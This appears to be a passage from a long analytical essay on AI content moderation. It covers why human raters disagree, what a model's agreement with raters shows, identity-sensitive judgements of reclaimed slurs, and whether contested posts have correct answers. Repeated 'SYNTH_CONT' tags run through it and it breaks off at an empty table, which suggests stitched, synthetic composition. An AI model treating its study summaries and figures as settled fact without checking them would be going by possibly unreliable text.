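| Self-applied slur | 25% | 83.3% | 0.24, keep | 0.48, remove |
| Coded insult | 83.3% | 25% | 0.24, keep | 0.01, keep |
| Death threat | 95% | 95% | 0.65, remove | 0.65, remove |

The method handles the death threat well in both versions. It protects the self-applied slur only if the model has learned to distinguish the group from everyone else. On a platform where most disagreement is political, both sides would favour removal and the group's objection would have little effect. The coded insult stays up either way, because removal requires agreement across groups and either side can block it.

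Requiring broad agreement fits Article 19's burden of proof, since a post stays up unless raters on both sides support removing it. A note is also less intrusive than a removal. But Confederation's supporters would probably have voted to keep the Polish meme, and a party with enough loyal raters could protect any slur that helped its campaign. Cross-group agreement is therefore better suited to adding information than to serving as the only test of what a targeted minority must put up with.

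### Reasons and participation in hard cases

Both human rights law and public deliberation judge a decision partly by how people reached it. *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) argues that research on AI moderation focuses too much on accuracy, the share of decisions a system gets right, and that the main goal should be legitimacy. Platforms exercise power over speech without a constitution or an election to authorise them, so they need another way to justify that power to their users.

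The article accepts that a system should be accurate, fast and transparent in easy cases, which have clear answers. Hard cases involve complex facts or conflicts between values, and people may reasonably disagree about the right decision even after careful thought. Even if such a post has a correct answer, a platform cannot rely on users to accept it, so it should give good reasons and let the people affected take part. The article suggests using language models to sort hard cases from easy ones, explain decisions, collect context for human reviewers and help users make their case.

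If a platform treats a post as easy whenever its raters agree, it may overlook people who were not asked and would have disagreed. When a group makes up a tenth of users, a random panel of five will include none of its members 59% of the time. The platform could therefore treat a post as easy even though only that group understands it.

Giving reasons does not remove the need for a target standard either. A reviewer can explain a decision politely, listen to the author and still misread the policy. Judging an explanation requires knowing what it should appeal to, such as a published rule or the aims listed in Article 19. A language model's explanation may also be partly invented, as OpenAI has warned.

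Careful procedures also take time. The Kenyan comment concerned an election in February 2025, and its author appealed first to Meta and then to the Board. Meta restored the comment in July, five months after the author posted it.

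## Whether disagreement comes from error, ambiguity or different norms

Before a platform spends months on a hard case, it should check that its raters actually disagree about what to allow. In the ten-rater case, some of the six who voted to remove the self-applied slur may have read too quickly and missed that the author was describing themself. Adding raters can cancel out this kind of error if it is random. If each rater is right 80% of the time and they err independently, a majority of five is right about 94% of the time.

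Raters may disagree because the post or the rule is ambiguous. They may lack a fact, such as whether the poster belongs to the group being discussed, and guess differently. Or the rule may have two reasonable readings. Adding more raters only shows which guess or reading is most common. The platform needs to supply the missing context or rewrite the rule.

Finally, all ten raters may have understood the post the same way but disagreed about whether anyone should use the word in public. Only this difference in norms forces the platform to choose whose standard to follow.

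The choice between standards therefore depends partly on how common each cause of disagreement is. If most disagreement were error, a majority vote would usually find the right answer. If most were ambiguity, a platform would do better to improve its written policy. The argument for giving targeted groups more weight because of what they know applies to ambiguity, while the argument for doing so because of the harm they face applies to differences in norms.

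### Noise and signal

Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, proposes "human label variation" as a single term for disagreement that comes from difficult cases, subjectivity or several plausible answers. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, distinguish noise, which hides a post's true label, from signal, which reflects something about the task or the people doing it.

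Whether disagreement is noise or signal depends on the task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is noise. Saying what a picture shows can produce some reasonable disagreement even with good guidelines. Deciding whether a sentence is sexist requires raters to use their own beliefs and experience. Kraus and Kroll say researchers should reduce noise with practice rounds, short sessions and pilot studies, then keep the disagreement that remains in the last two tasks as signal.

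Dividing rater disagreement into signal and noise is too coarse for moderation. Raters may disagree about what a blurry picture shows or about what counts as sexist, and a sharper picture might settle only the first question. Both disagreements are signal, but only the one about sexism might require choosing a standard.

Kraus and Kroll also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. They retell the story of researchers whose definition of television violence was so precise that it put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime drama. The raters agreed with each other, but viewers probably would not have agreed with them.

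### Four checks

Each cause should leave a different pattern when researchers collect more labels:

| Check | Error | Ambiguity | Different norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same rater again | Answers often change | Answers may change | Answers mostly stay the same |
| Supply missing context | Little effect | Disagreement falls | Disagreement remains |
| Compare raters within and between groups | No pattern | A pattern if one group knows more | More agreement among people who share an outlook |
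| Ask what the post means, then whether to remove it | Scattered answers to both | A split over meaning | Agreement on meaning, a split over removal |

Raters contradict themselves surprisingly often. Abercrombie et al. (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, found that people gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four language-labelling tasks. To see what this implies for disagreement between people, let p be the probability that a particular rater votes to remove a particular post on a given occasion. Two votes by that rater on the post will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaging over raters gives

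disagreement between raters − raters' disagreement with themselves = 2 × variance of p between raters

If every rater is equally likely to remove or keep a post each time they see it, two raters disagree 50% of the time and each contradicts themself 50% of the time, so none of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. If half the raters always remove the post and half always keep it, no one contradicts themself, and all of the disagreement reflects lasting differences. If two raters disagree 40% of the time and each contradicts themself 25% of the time, lasting differences account for the remaining 15 percentage points.

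Asking raters to judge the same post again can mislead. They may repeat a mistake because they remember their earlier answer, or change their answer because they see two real meanings in the post.

Clearer rules can remove a lot of disagreement. For *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2023), two of the researchers labelled tweets as political or not. They agreed on about 76% of the first batch, discussed their disagreements, and then agreed on about 91% of the next. But two colleagues can settle on a convention without either changing their mind. The raters who followed Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines may likewise have agreed more without their norms becoming more similar.

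A cleaner check gives raters a fact without telling them how to use it. Chance and colleagues did nearly this with reclaimed slurs. Agreement stayed low whether raters assumed that the author was a group member or an outsider, so uncertainty about membership cannot have been the main cause of disagreement. The raters may still have lacked other context, such as the author's tone or audience.

### Separating carelessness from a group's view

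To compare groups fairly, researchers have to distinguish a group with its own view from a group with careless members. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, built a statistical model for this. It assumes that each group has one true label for each post. A rater who is paying attention gives the group's label, and one who isn't picks a label out of habit:

probability of a label = c × (1 if it is the group's label, otherwise 0) + (1 − c) × habitual rate of using that label

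The model estimates c, the share of posts on which the rater pays attention, together with the groups' labels. A rater who disagrees with their own group on all sorts of posts looks careless, whereas several reliable raters who agree with each other but not with everyone else look like a group with a different view.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated votes by 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, with five labels for each of 500 items. As the groups differed on more items, majority voting got the minority's label wrong more often, while NUTMEG still recovered most labels for both groups. Its estimates of each rater's carefulness correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for an older model that assumes one right answer for everyone.

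However, the simulation was based on the same assumption as the model, that a group has only one view. With real raters, NUTMEG would tend to treat the group member who voted to remove the self-applied slur as careless. It also does not model ambiguity separately. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how they agree with each other rather than by demographic traits.

### Agreeing that a headline is false

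Disagreement about facts is easier to separate from disagreement about removal when researchers ask about both. Appel and colleagues did this in a survey of 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2021. Each participant saw two political headlines, one favouring their own party and one favouring the opposing party, and read that fact-checkers had established both as false.

The researchers wanted to separate three explanations for partisan conflict: the parties might disagree about what is true, protect falsehoods that help their own side, or have different preferences about removing falsehoods in general.

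| Response to the false headlines | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The platform should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| I would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

Protecting one's own side played a limited part in the disagreement. Democrats wanted to remove 75% of the headlines that favoured Republicans and 64% of those that favoured Democrats. Republicans were equally reluctant to remove both kinds.

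Despite the warning, participants still rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate, and beliefs differed somewhat by party. Averaged over both kinds of headline, Democrats believed about 18% and Republicans about 26.5%. Even if believing a headline completely determined whether someone would remove it, this 8.5-point difference could explain at most a quarter of the 35-point gap in support for removal.

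Appel and colleagues also found that the gap between the parties remained among participants who rated the headlines inaccurate, and for eight headlines that both parties rated about equally inaccurate. In a statistical analysis, beliefs about accuracy explained about 62% of Democrats' leniency towards headlines that helped their side, but only a small part of the general gap between the parties.

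In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) asked 2,564 respondents to judge posts about elections, vaccines, the Holocaust and climate change. Even respondents with accurate beliefs about the subject differed along partisan lines over whether to remove the posts.

People who agree that a headline is false may still disagree about other facts, such as how much harm it does or whether a company that can remove it will use that power fairly. Appel and colleagues suggest that some Republicans may oppose removal because they think moderation disproportionately targets their side. That belief is partly factual, so the gap that Appel and colleagues call a difference in preferences isn't purely a difference in norms.

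The gap may not be permanent either. An earlier study they cite found that Democrats were then the stronger defenders of free speech. People may adopt their party leaders' positions, so a system trained on those preferences could become outdated when the leaders change their minds.

### Disputes among moderators who share rules

People who enforce the same rules should disagree less often about norms. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 subreddits over the five years ending in November 2022. They counted a case as disputed when at least two moderators, human or automated, made opposite decisions about it.

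Disputed cases accounted for 13.54% of the logged actions. The share of comments in dispute must have been smaller, at most about 8% of the 3.7 million, because each disputed case involves at least two actions.

Many disputes began with an obvious mistake by a bot. One filter removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it matched "tren", a term on a list meant to block discussion of transgender topics. The paper's two figures for the bots' role are hard to reconcile. It reports that 46% of the disputed actions involved a bot, but that 87% of disputed sequences started with a bot and ended with a human. By either figure, much of this disagreement was between people and crude software rather than between people with different values.

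Only a minority of comments had stated reasons, but these show what else the disputes concerned. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading (when users of one forum go to another in groups to sway its discussions) were also more common in disputed cases. Comments about suicide made up 1.5% of disputed cases and almost none of the others. Formatting rules rarely caused disputes.

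Whether a comment counts as trolling or brigading depends on what its author intended, which a moderator often cannot tell from one comment. Two moderators could share a norm against trolling and still disagree about whether a question was sincere. Disputes about hate speech are harder to classify, because moderators may disagree about the author's meaning, the rule or how much hostility to tolerate.

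Alipour and colleagues also measured how much a comment's text helped a language model predict the final decision. The text generally helped less in disputes between humans than in undisputed human decisions, but more in disputes that involved a bot. This fits the view that bots make plain errors, while human disputes depend on something outside the text, which could be missing context or the moderators' own norms. The measure cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

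Human moderators who reversed another moderator's decision had, on average, served 51 days longer than the person they reversed. The researchers see this as experienced moderators correcting newer ones. The gap may also arise because new moderators hesitate to overrule senior colleagues.

The logs are an imperfect record of disagreement. Moderators sometimes remove a whole discussion and later restore it, which looks like a dispute even if everyone agreed with both steps. Most comments probably never got a second opinion, so a colleague might have reversed some of the undisputed decisions. The subreddits had also chosen to publish their logs, and many of these subreddits were political or controversial.

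### How far demographics explain a rater's view

Even a large difference between groups can explain little of the disagreement between individuals. If a population had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and the removal rates of 69% and 34% applied to every headline, two random people would disagree about removal 50% of the time, and two members of the same party would still disagree 44% of the time. Party would therefore account for about 12% of the disagreement. By the same calculation, the three-point difference that Chen and Lee found between women and men would account for about 0.1%.

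Some group differences are still systematic. In a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, cited by Ivey and colleagues, conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 papers, reports that raters' political and racial attitudes also correlate with how they judge African American English. Demographics do not consistently explain disagreement on tasks with less social content, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) also describes the evidence as mixed, especially for gender.

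In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested whether demographics improve predictions of individual toxicity ratings beyond what raters' survey answers provide. The survey answers covered matters such as which forums people used and whether they considered toxic content a problem. The researchers gave four models different information about each rater and had them predict ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. The table shows the average error, so lower is better.

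| Information given to the model | Best model | Other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.75 | 0.76–0.81 |
| Text and demographics | 0.71 | 0.73–0.79 |
| Text and survey answers | 0.70 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Text and past ratings | 0.66 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Text, survey answers and past ratings | 0.69 | 0.67–0.73 |
| All of these, with demographics | 0.61 | 0.66–0.72 |

Adding demographics to survey answers and past ratings reduced the error by 0.08 in the best model but by only 0.01 in the other three. Jaggi and colleagues' conclusion that demographics may add little is therefore well supported for those three models but doubtful for the best one. Adding survey answers to past ratings made the best model worse, which suggests that the smaller differences in its error are unreliable.

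Even with all this information, the best model's error was only 19% lower than with the text alone. The remaining error could come from carelessness, ambiguity or personal values that the survey did not measure. Each participant rated each of their 20 texts only once, so the data cannot show how often they would have rated the same text differently a second time.

Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) found little benefit from adding demographics to a model of raters' behaviour. Xu and Jurgens connect such results to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring an individual's view from a group's average. A 2025 follow-up by Orlikowski and colleagues suggests that models trained with demographic details mostly learn about particular raters instead of patterns that hold across a group.

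Disagreement can come from different norms rather than error even when demographics predict it poorly, because people of the same age, race and gender can have different values. The survey by Xu and Jurgens cites evidence that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. A platform that looked only for demographic differences could miss most of the normative disagreement among its raters.

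### How much disagreement is normative

None of these studies separates all three causes on the same posts, so any figure for the normative share is a rough estimate. In Gordon and colleagues' toxicity data, random pairs of ratings disagreed about 38% of the time. If those raters contradicted themselves as often as Abercrombie et al. found in other tasks, inconsistency would account for 25 of those 38 percentage points. The other 13, about a third of the disagreement, would be lasting differences between people.

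The result depends heavily on the rate of inconsistency. At 10%, lasting differences would make up about three-quarters of the disagreement, but at 35% they would make up less than a tenth. Some of those lasting differences would be differences in knowledge, such as whether a rater recognises a coded insult.

Sandri and colleagues (2023) sorted disagreements about offensive language into careless labelling, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Subjectivity was the most common, according to Xu and Jurgens. But the method classified texts rather than raters, so a text on a divisive subject could count as a clash of personal views even if some raters had misunderstood it.

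When raters give their own views on contested posts, a reasonable guess is that different norms cause a third of their disagreement, though anything from a tenth to three-quarters is plausible. The share is probably higher when everyone understands the post and knows the relevant facts, as most participants did with the false headlines. It is probably lower among moderators who share rules, because many of their disputes start with a bad filter or an author whose intentions are unclear.

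## What agreement between a model and human raters shows

If raters disagree partly because they hold different norms, a model that learns from their judgements will learn those norms too. Some norms depend on who the author is. For example, a person may accept a reclaimed slur from a member of the group it names but object when an outsider posts the same words. A model that makes the same distinction may have learned how people use the word, or it may be treating authors unequally under a rule that is supposed to apply to everyone. Its agreement rate with human raters would be the same in both cases.

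### An experiment with 210,000 invented posts

Davidson (2025), in *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, an article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, tested whether models that take images as well as text judge hate speech in context as people do. He describes the design further in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (2025), which reuses the same human data. He made images that looked like screenshots of social media posts and varied six attributes independently:

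| Attribute | Versions |
|---|---|
| Slur | None, generic insult, sexist, homophobic, racist, reclaimed, anti-White |
| Swearing | Present or absent |
| Topic | Sports, politics, entertainment, workplace or everyday life, with ten variations of each |
| Author | Black woman, Black man, White woman, White man or anonymous, with ten variations of each |
| Reply | None, agreeing or disagreeing |
| Likes | 0–5 or 25–50 |

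There are 7 × 2 × 50 × 50 × 3 × 2 = 210,000 possible combinations, and Davidson created all of them.

He then recruited 1,854 American adults through Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants. His quotas followed census figures but included extra Black and LGBT+ people, whom hate speech often targets. Each participant read a short policy based on X's rules on hateful conduct, then chose which post in each of 15 random pairs was more likely to violate the policy. The models also received a policy and judged simulated posts.

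Because the attributes vary independently, posts by Black and White authors contain the same mix of words, topics and replies on average. Any systematic difference in how often people choose them must therefore come from the author's apparent identity:

author effect = share of Black authors' posts chosen − share of White authors' posts chosen

Researchers can calculate the author effect separately for each kind of slur. A negative effect for reclaimed slurs means people were more lenient when the author appeared to be Black. Researchers can then calculate the same figure for a model and compare the two.

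Davidson found that the larger, more advanced models took context into account and came close to the participants' judgements. An earlier audit of OpenAI's GPT-4o, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* (Davidson, 2024), found that the model considered the author's race when deciding whether racist language or a reclaimed slur broke the policy, much as people did. A later version of the paper reports that GPT-4o and people were particularly close on norms about reclaimed slurs.

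The models did not fully match the human raters. In the *Nature Human Behaviour* article, Davidson reports widespread biases linked to the demographics of a post's author and to particular words, especially in smaller models. Some models also responded strongly to visual signs of identity, such as profile pictures. Prompting could increase the models' sensitivity to context but not eliminate it. A platform that wants the author's identity to make no difference therefore cannot assume that telling a model to ignore it will be enough.

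### What a choice between two posts leaves out

Davidson's participants chose the worse of two posts but didn't say whether they would remove either one. People who rank posts the same way can still disagree about how bad a post must be to warrant removal, so a model could match every choice and still remove far more or far less than the participants wanted.

It is also unclear which standard the participants followed. The one-paragraph policy they read banned direct attacks on people over characteristics such as race and sexual orientation, but had no rule about reclaimed slurs or about who was writing. Röttger and colleagues' raters seemed to fall back on their own views when they had only a one-sentence definition, and Davidson's participants may have done the same. A model that matches them could be applying the policy as they did, or reproducing opinions they would have held without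 it.

Davidson later ran the same pairs through six reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but the task was worded slightly differently. People had chosen the post more likely to violate the policy, whereas the models had to choose which post "should be prioritized for manual review" under it. The number of likes has little to do with whether a post attacks someone, but having more likes is a good reason to review a post first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a post's 26 likes, compared with 2 on the other post, as a sign of greater potential harm. If a participant had ignored the likes and chosen the other post, the participant and the model could both have answered their own questions correctly.

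### How much agreement is possible

These six models chose the same post as the participant 84% to 97% of the time when the slurs in the two posts were furthest apart in offensiveness, but only 51% to 63% of the time on the pairs that each model reasoned about longest. Chance agreement is about 50% when the two posts are randomly ordered, so Cohen's kappa would be roughly 0.68 to 0.94 for the first group of pairs and 0.02 to 0.26 for the second.

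The low figures do not necessarily mean that the models judged the hard pairs badly. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair, even a model that always sides with the majority will agree with a randomly chosen person only 60% of the time. A model that reproduces the split, by giving each answer as often as people do, will agree even less often:

| How people split | Model that always follows the majority | Model that reproduces the split |
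|---|---|---|
| 100–0 | 100% | 100% |
| 80–20 | 80% | 68% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 52% |
| 50–50 | 50% | 50% |

The last column is the chance that the model and the person both give the first answer or both give the second. With a 60–40 split, for instance, it is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A model that ignores the minority therefore gets a higher agreement rate than one that represents it, which is the wrong order for a developer who wants a distributionally pluralistic model.

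A model could reach 60% agreement with human raters by matching the majority every time on posts that divide people 60 to 40, or by being wrong on four out of ten posts when people are unanimous. Distinguishing these cases requires several human judgements of each item. Davidson had only one per pair, so his data cannot show how close the models came to the highest possible agreement.

A model's ratings may also be useful even when they agree poorly with people's. Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) compared human ratings with those of two older models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models' ratings followed people's for explicit attributes such as insults, but were reversed for more evaluative ones such as respect. If the reversal is consistent, a developer can invert the ratings and use them. Combining the models' ratings of separate attributes in a statistical model accounted for up to 71%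 of the variation in human-derived hate speech scores, and worked better than asking the language models for a verdict directly.

A moderation system that acted on the reversed ratings would still make bad decisions. To fix this, its developers would need to change how they used the model's answers, but they might not need to train the model further on how people judge hate speech.

### Two explanations for an identity-sensitive judgement

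Suppose a platform bans attacks on people because of their race and has no rule about particular words. Its system might apply the ban like this:

remove if the probability that the post is an attack, given the words, author and context, is greater than a threshold

The author's identity can change the probability, in which case the system is using it as evidence of what the post means. It can also change the threshold, in which case the system requires stronger evidence against some authors than against others.

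Suppose that on one forum, 10% of uses of a slur by members of the group it targets are attacks, compared with 80% of uses by outsiders. A system that estimates these chances accurately and removes posts with more than a 50% chance of being an attack would keep a member's post and remove an outsider's. A system that estimates a 60% chance for both posts would make the same decisions if its threshold were 70% for members and 50% for outsiders. A researcher who saw only the decisions could not tell which system had estimated the chances accurately and which had been stricter with outsiders.

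The case for the first explanation is that people can mean different things by the same word. A system that ignored the author would have to treat friendly and hostile uses alike, so it would either remove the group's ordinary speech or leave up attacks on its members. Considering the author might therefore be the only way to apply one rule correctly to everyone.

The models' reasoning offers some support for this explanation. Three people coded 200 summaries of how Gemini had reached its decisions in Davidson's later experiment. When a post contained a reclaimed anti-Black slur, some summaries referred to the term's different meaning in African American Vernacular English, and in these cases Gemini prioritised posts by White authors for review. But such summaries do not always reflect how a model reached its decision, and Davidson could not establish whether these did.

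There is also evidence that models judge statements differently depending on the speaker's race. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements*, had multimodal models rate how polite or offensive statements were, and varied the supposed speaker's race. The models were far more likely to call a statement "very offensive" when the text attributed it to a Black speaker, and more likely to call the same statement "not offensive" when the speaker was Asian. Visual cues produced smaller gaps.

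This bias is the opposite of leniency towards Black authors who use a reclaimed slur. Both depend on identity, and one model could show both. The fact that a model takes race into account therefore does not show whether it understands how people use language.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The two explanations predict author effects in different places. If a model uses race only to interpret reclaimed slurs, race should make little difference to a complaint about work or a comment about sports. Consider two invented models tested on Davidson's seven kinds of post, with author effects in percentage points:

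| Posts | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed slur | −21 | −21 | −3 |
| Each of the other six kinds | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Average over all seven | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Both models match people's average author effect. Model A makes the same distinction people make, whereas Model B is slightly more lenient towards Black authors whatever they write. Researchers can't see this difference in the average, so they have to examine each kind of post separately.

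They could also give the model better evidence about what the author meant. In the forum above, the odds that an outsider's post is an attack are 4 to 1. Suppose a reply makes clear that the author and the person addressed are friends, and that such a reply is 20 times as likely after a friendly use as after an attack. The odds of an attack then fall to 4 to 20, a probability of about 17%. A system that applied the 50% threshold to everyone would now keep the outsider's post too. A system that removed it however friendly the context was would probably be holding outsiders to a stricter rule.

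Some people would defend that stricter rule because they object to who is using the word rather than to what they mean, so they think outsiders should not use it even among friends. A platform could adopt this norm, but it should then state in its policy that the rule depends on the speaker's identity. If the stated rule bans only attacks, a system that removes friendly posts by outsiders is misapplying it, even if most raters would remove them too.

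Even with a single threshold, the system's estimates may be inaccurate. It might estimate that 40% of group members' uses of the word are attacks when the true figure is 10%. Checking this requires evidence from people who know how the group uses the word. *Harmful speech detection by language models exhibits gender queer dialect bias* (2024) provides some evidence. For the study, researchers wrote 109 templates for harmless uses of slurs for LGBTQ+ people and asked gender-queer annotators how harmful each text would be, depending on the speaker's identity. They then tested five language models on the texts and found a bias in how the models classified this way of speaking.

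A model could have matched a pool of outsiders on the same texts and passed as accurate. The annotation study of three reclaimed slurs showed that group members often disagree about such words, so they are not infallible judges either. But their decisions to report posts in that study were more closely linked to whether the use was derogatory and whether the author had aimed the word at themself. Those features describe how the author used the word, so they are better evidence of meaning than race alone.

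An accurate estimate may still be unfair to the author. An outsider who uses the word harmlessly has the post removed because most outsiders who use it are hostile. Members of the group can be misjudged too. Davidson's models inferred race from names and profile pictures, which are misleading for some people. A member who posts anonymously might not get the benefit of the doubt that a member with a recognisable photo gets. A platform could reduce these errors by relying on the conversation whenever it gives clearer evidence than the author's apparent race. Ignoring the author entirely would avoid them, but the platform would then remove more of the group's own harmless posts or leave up more attacks.

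### Agreement with one pool limits agreement with another

Davidson's results describe agreement with one pool of American adults, and another pool might have judged the same posts differently. When two pools disagree, a model that closely matches one cannot match the other equally well.

Suppose the majorities of two pools differ on 20 posts out of 100, and a model agrees with the first pool on 95. If the five posts on which it differs from the first pool are all among the 80 on which the pools agree, the model differs from the second pool on those five and on the 20 disputed posts, so it agrees with the second pool on 75. If all five are among the 20 disputed posts, the model differs from the second pool only on the other 15, so it agrees with that pool on 85.

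More generally, let d be the share of posts on which the two majorities differ, and e the share on which the model differs from the first. If every decision is either "remove" or "keep",

lowest possible agreement with the second pool = 1 − d − e

highest possible agreement with the second pool = 1 − |d − e|

The lowest figure applies when d + e ≤ 1. The model's average agreement with the two pools cannot exceed 1 − d/2, which is 90% in this example. Better training cannot raise that limit, because the model must disagree with one pool on each disputed post.

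The effect is larger across countries. *Multi3Hate* (2024) presents 300 memes, each in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, with labels from people in different countries. On average, the labels from two countries agreed on 74% of memes, less than for randomly formed groups of annotators. Agreement was lowest between the United States and India, at 67%, which the researchers attribute to cultural factors.

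When the American and Indian labels agree on 67% of memes, d is 0.33. If every label was either "hateful" or "not hateful", a model that matched the American labels on 90% of memes would match the Indian ones on between 57% and 77%. No model could average more than 83.5% agreement with the two countries' labels.

Five vision-language models, which process images and text together, agreed more with the American labels than with those from any other country, even when the meme and the prompt were both in the other country's main language. Translating the input therefore didn't make the models apply the standards of the people who speak that language. These models are about two years old, and newer ones may do better, but a platform that wanted to follow Indian users' judgement could not check whether a model does so by testing it in Hindi against American raters' labels.

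An overall score can also hide differences between groups of annotators within a country. Kamruzzaman and Kim found that models agreed more with Asian annotators than with Black annotators, and more with women than with men. Adding demographic information rarely improved agreement. If Black annotators made up a tenth of a pool, a model could agree with them 60% of the time and with everyone else 90% of the time, and still have an overall agreement rate of 87%.

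### AOL's users, moderators and AI system

In Barnoy's study of AOL comments, users agreed with the AI system in 64.7% of decisions and with the professional moderators in 54.3%. This difference does not by itself show that the AI system had learned the public's standard better than the moderators had.

However, the users chose to keep comments in 66% of their decisions, so a program that kept all ten comments would have agreed with them that often, slightly more than the AI system did. The chance agreement figures imply that the AI system allowed about seven of the ten comments and the moderators about five. More than half of the AI system's 10.4-point lead over the moderators arose because it usually kept comments, as the users did. It would have had that part of the lead even if it had chosen at random which comments to keep.

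The decisions also had different consequences, because the AI system only held comments for a human check, whereas the moderators blocked them. Holding a doubtful comment can be reasonable even if it turns out to be acceptable, because a human can correct the mistake before the comment is permanently blocked. Treating "hold" and "block" as the same label assumes that the AI system and the moderators were making the same decision.

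The users' majority and the moderators reached the same decision on only four of the ten comments. This follows from the item-by-item results, in which the AI system matched both on three comments and neither on one. Ten comments are too few to establish how often users and moderators disagree across the site. But a model that agreed with the users on all ten would have agreed with the moderators on only four, so AOL would need to decide whose standard it wanted before treating agreement with either group as a success.

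### When models agree or disagree with each other

Developers can't avoid choosing a pool of people by comparing models with each other, partly because models can disagree too. Fasching and Lelkes compared seven AI systems in a 2025 study described in Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*. They generated 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups by combining "all" or "some" with the name of a group and a phrase. According to PsyPost's *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies new study reveals*, the study used 55 standard phrases typical of hate speech, and a basic sentence might read "All immigrants are criminals". Some sentences also encouraged hostility or violence.

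The systems' evaluations were inconsistent. Some treated a slur as harmful even in a positive sentence, which would be correct under a policy that bans the word outright but wrong under one that bans only attacks. The sentences had no identified authors or surrounding conversation, so the results cannot show how the systems would treat a reclaimed slur used by a member of the group.

When moderation systems disagree, some of them must be wrong under any single standard. If four systems would remove a sentence and three would keep it, at least three are mistaken, whichever decision is right. But if each system serves a different platform with its own policy, all seven could be correct.

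Agreement among models is no more conclusive. Berlin and Swanda's three models were unanimous more often than their human annotators, but that alone does not show that the models were right, because they would also have agreed if they had shared a misreading.

Suppose two models each make the right decision on 80% of posts. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of posts. If they instead agree on 95%, they differ on 5%, and exactly one of them is wrong on each of those posts. Each model is therefore wrong alone on 2.5% of posts, and both are wrong on 17.5%, which is the rest of each model's 20% error rate. Using the second model to check the first would miss these shared errors, which are 87.5% of the first model's errors.

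### Judging one model by different standards

Suppose a model keeps reclaimed slurs from members of the group and removes them from outsiders, and that this matches what most members of a representative rater pool would do. Whether the model is right depends on its target standard:

| Target standard | Whether the model's decisions are right |
|---|---|
| The public's judgement | Yes, because it follows the representative majority |
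| The targeted group's judgement | Only if the group's members make the same distinction |
| A written policy that bans the word outright | No, because it keeps members' posts |
| A written policy that bans only attacks | Only if outsiders' posts are attacks and members' posts are not |
| A community's own standard | It depends on the forum |
| Human rights law | Only if each removal serves a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate |
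| Public deliberation | It depends on the principles the participants adopted |

The first row is the only one in which the raters' agreement determines whether the model is right. In the other rows, their agreement may be useful evidence, for example if they applied the written policy carefully, but the model could match them perfectly and still be wrong. It could also be right when it disagrees with them, for example if it leaves up a post whose author uses a slur for themselves, under a written exception that most raters overlooked.

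When all of these standards require the same decision, evaluators can identify a failure without choosing between them. For example, probably none of the standards would allow a platform to remove a Black author's harmless comment about sports but keep the same comment from a White author. A model that does this fails under all of them, even if some raters would have made the same decisions.

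## Whether a contested post has a correct answer

When two standards disagree about a post, one of them may be mistaken. Whether that is possible depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether they can be true. If there is a fact about whether the self-applied slur should stay up, all ten raters could be wrong about it. Otherwise, collecting more labels can't help a platform find the right answer, because there isn't one.

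### From votes to a duty

Six of the ten raters voted to remove the post, but it does not follow that the platform ought to remove it. This follows from Hume's Law, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, means that a valid argument for an evaluative conclusion needs an evaluative premise, apart from trivial cases.

More votes would not show whether a contested post has a correct answer. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that someone who prefers one option to another may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, or may be trying to influence the AI system. Better data could separate some of these cases, but even a perfect record of sincere, well-informed votes would only describe what people think.

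This problem arose with Delphi, a model trained on crowd workers' judgements of everyday situations. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), its developers call their approach descriptive, meaning that Delphi reports what people believe to be wrong, but they acknowledge that they treated majority votes as the correct answers when they tested it. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) reply in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that a model that judges new situations prescribes what people ought to do, even if its developers call it descriptive.

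Talat and colleagues contrast moral judgements with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Anyone could check the guesses by weighing the ox, but there is no similar check on an average moral judgement. They also note that in parts of Europe a majority holds anti-Roma views, which a model trained on local judgements could inherit. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) expresses doubt that reporting the split would solve the problem, since knowing that 70% of annotators approve of an action and 30% don't may not settle what a machine should do.

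Each candidate standard therefore needs a premise that connects the facts to a duty:

| Target standard | Fact about the post | Premise that turns it into a duty |
|---|---|---|
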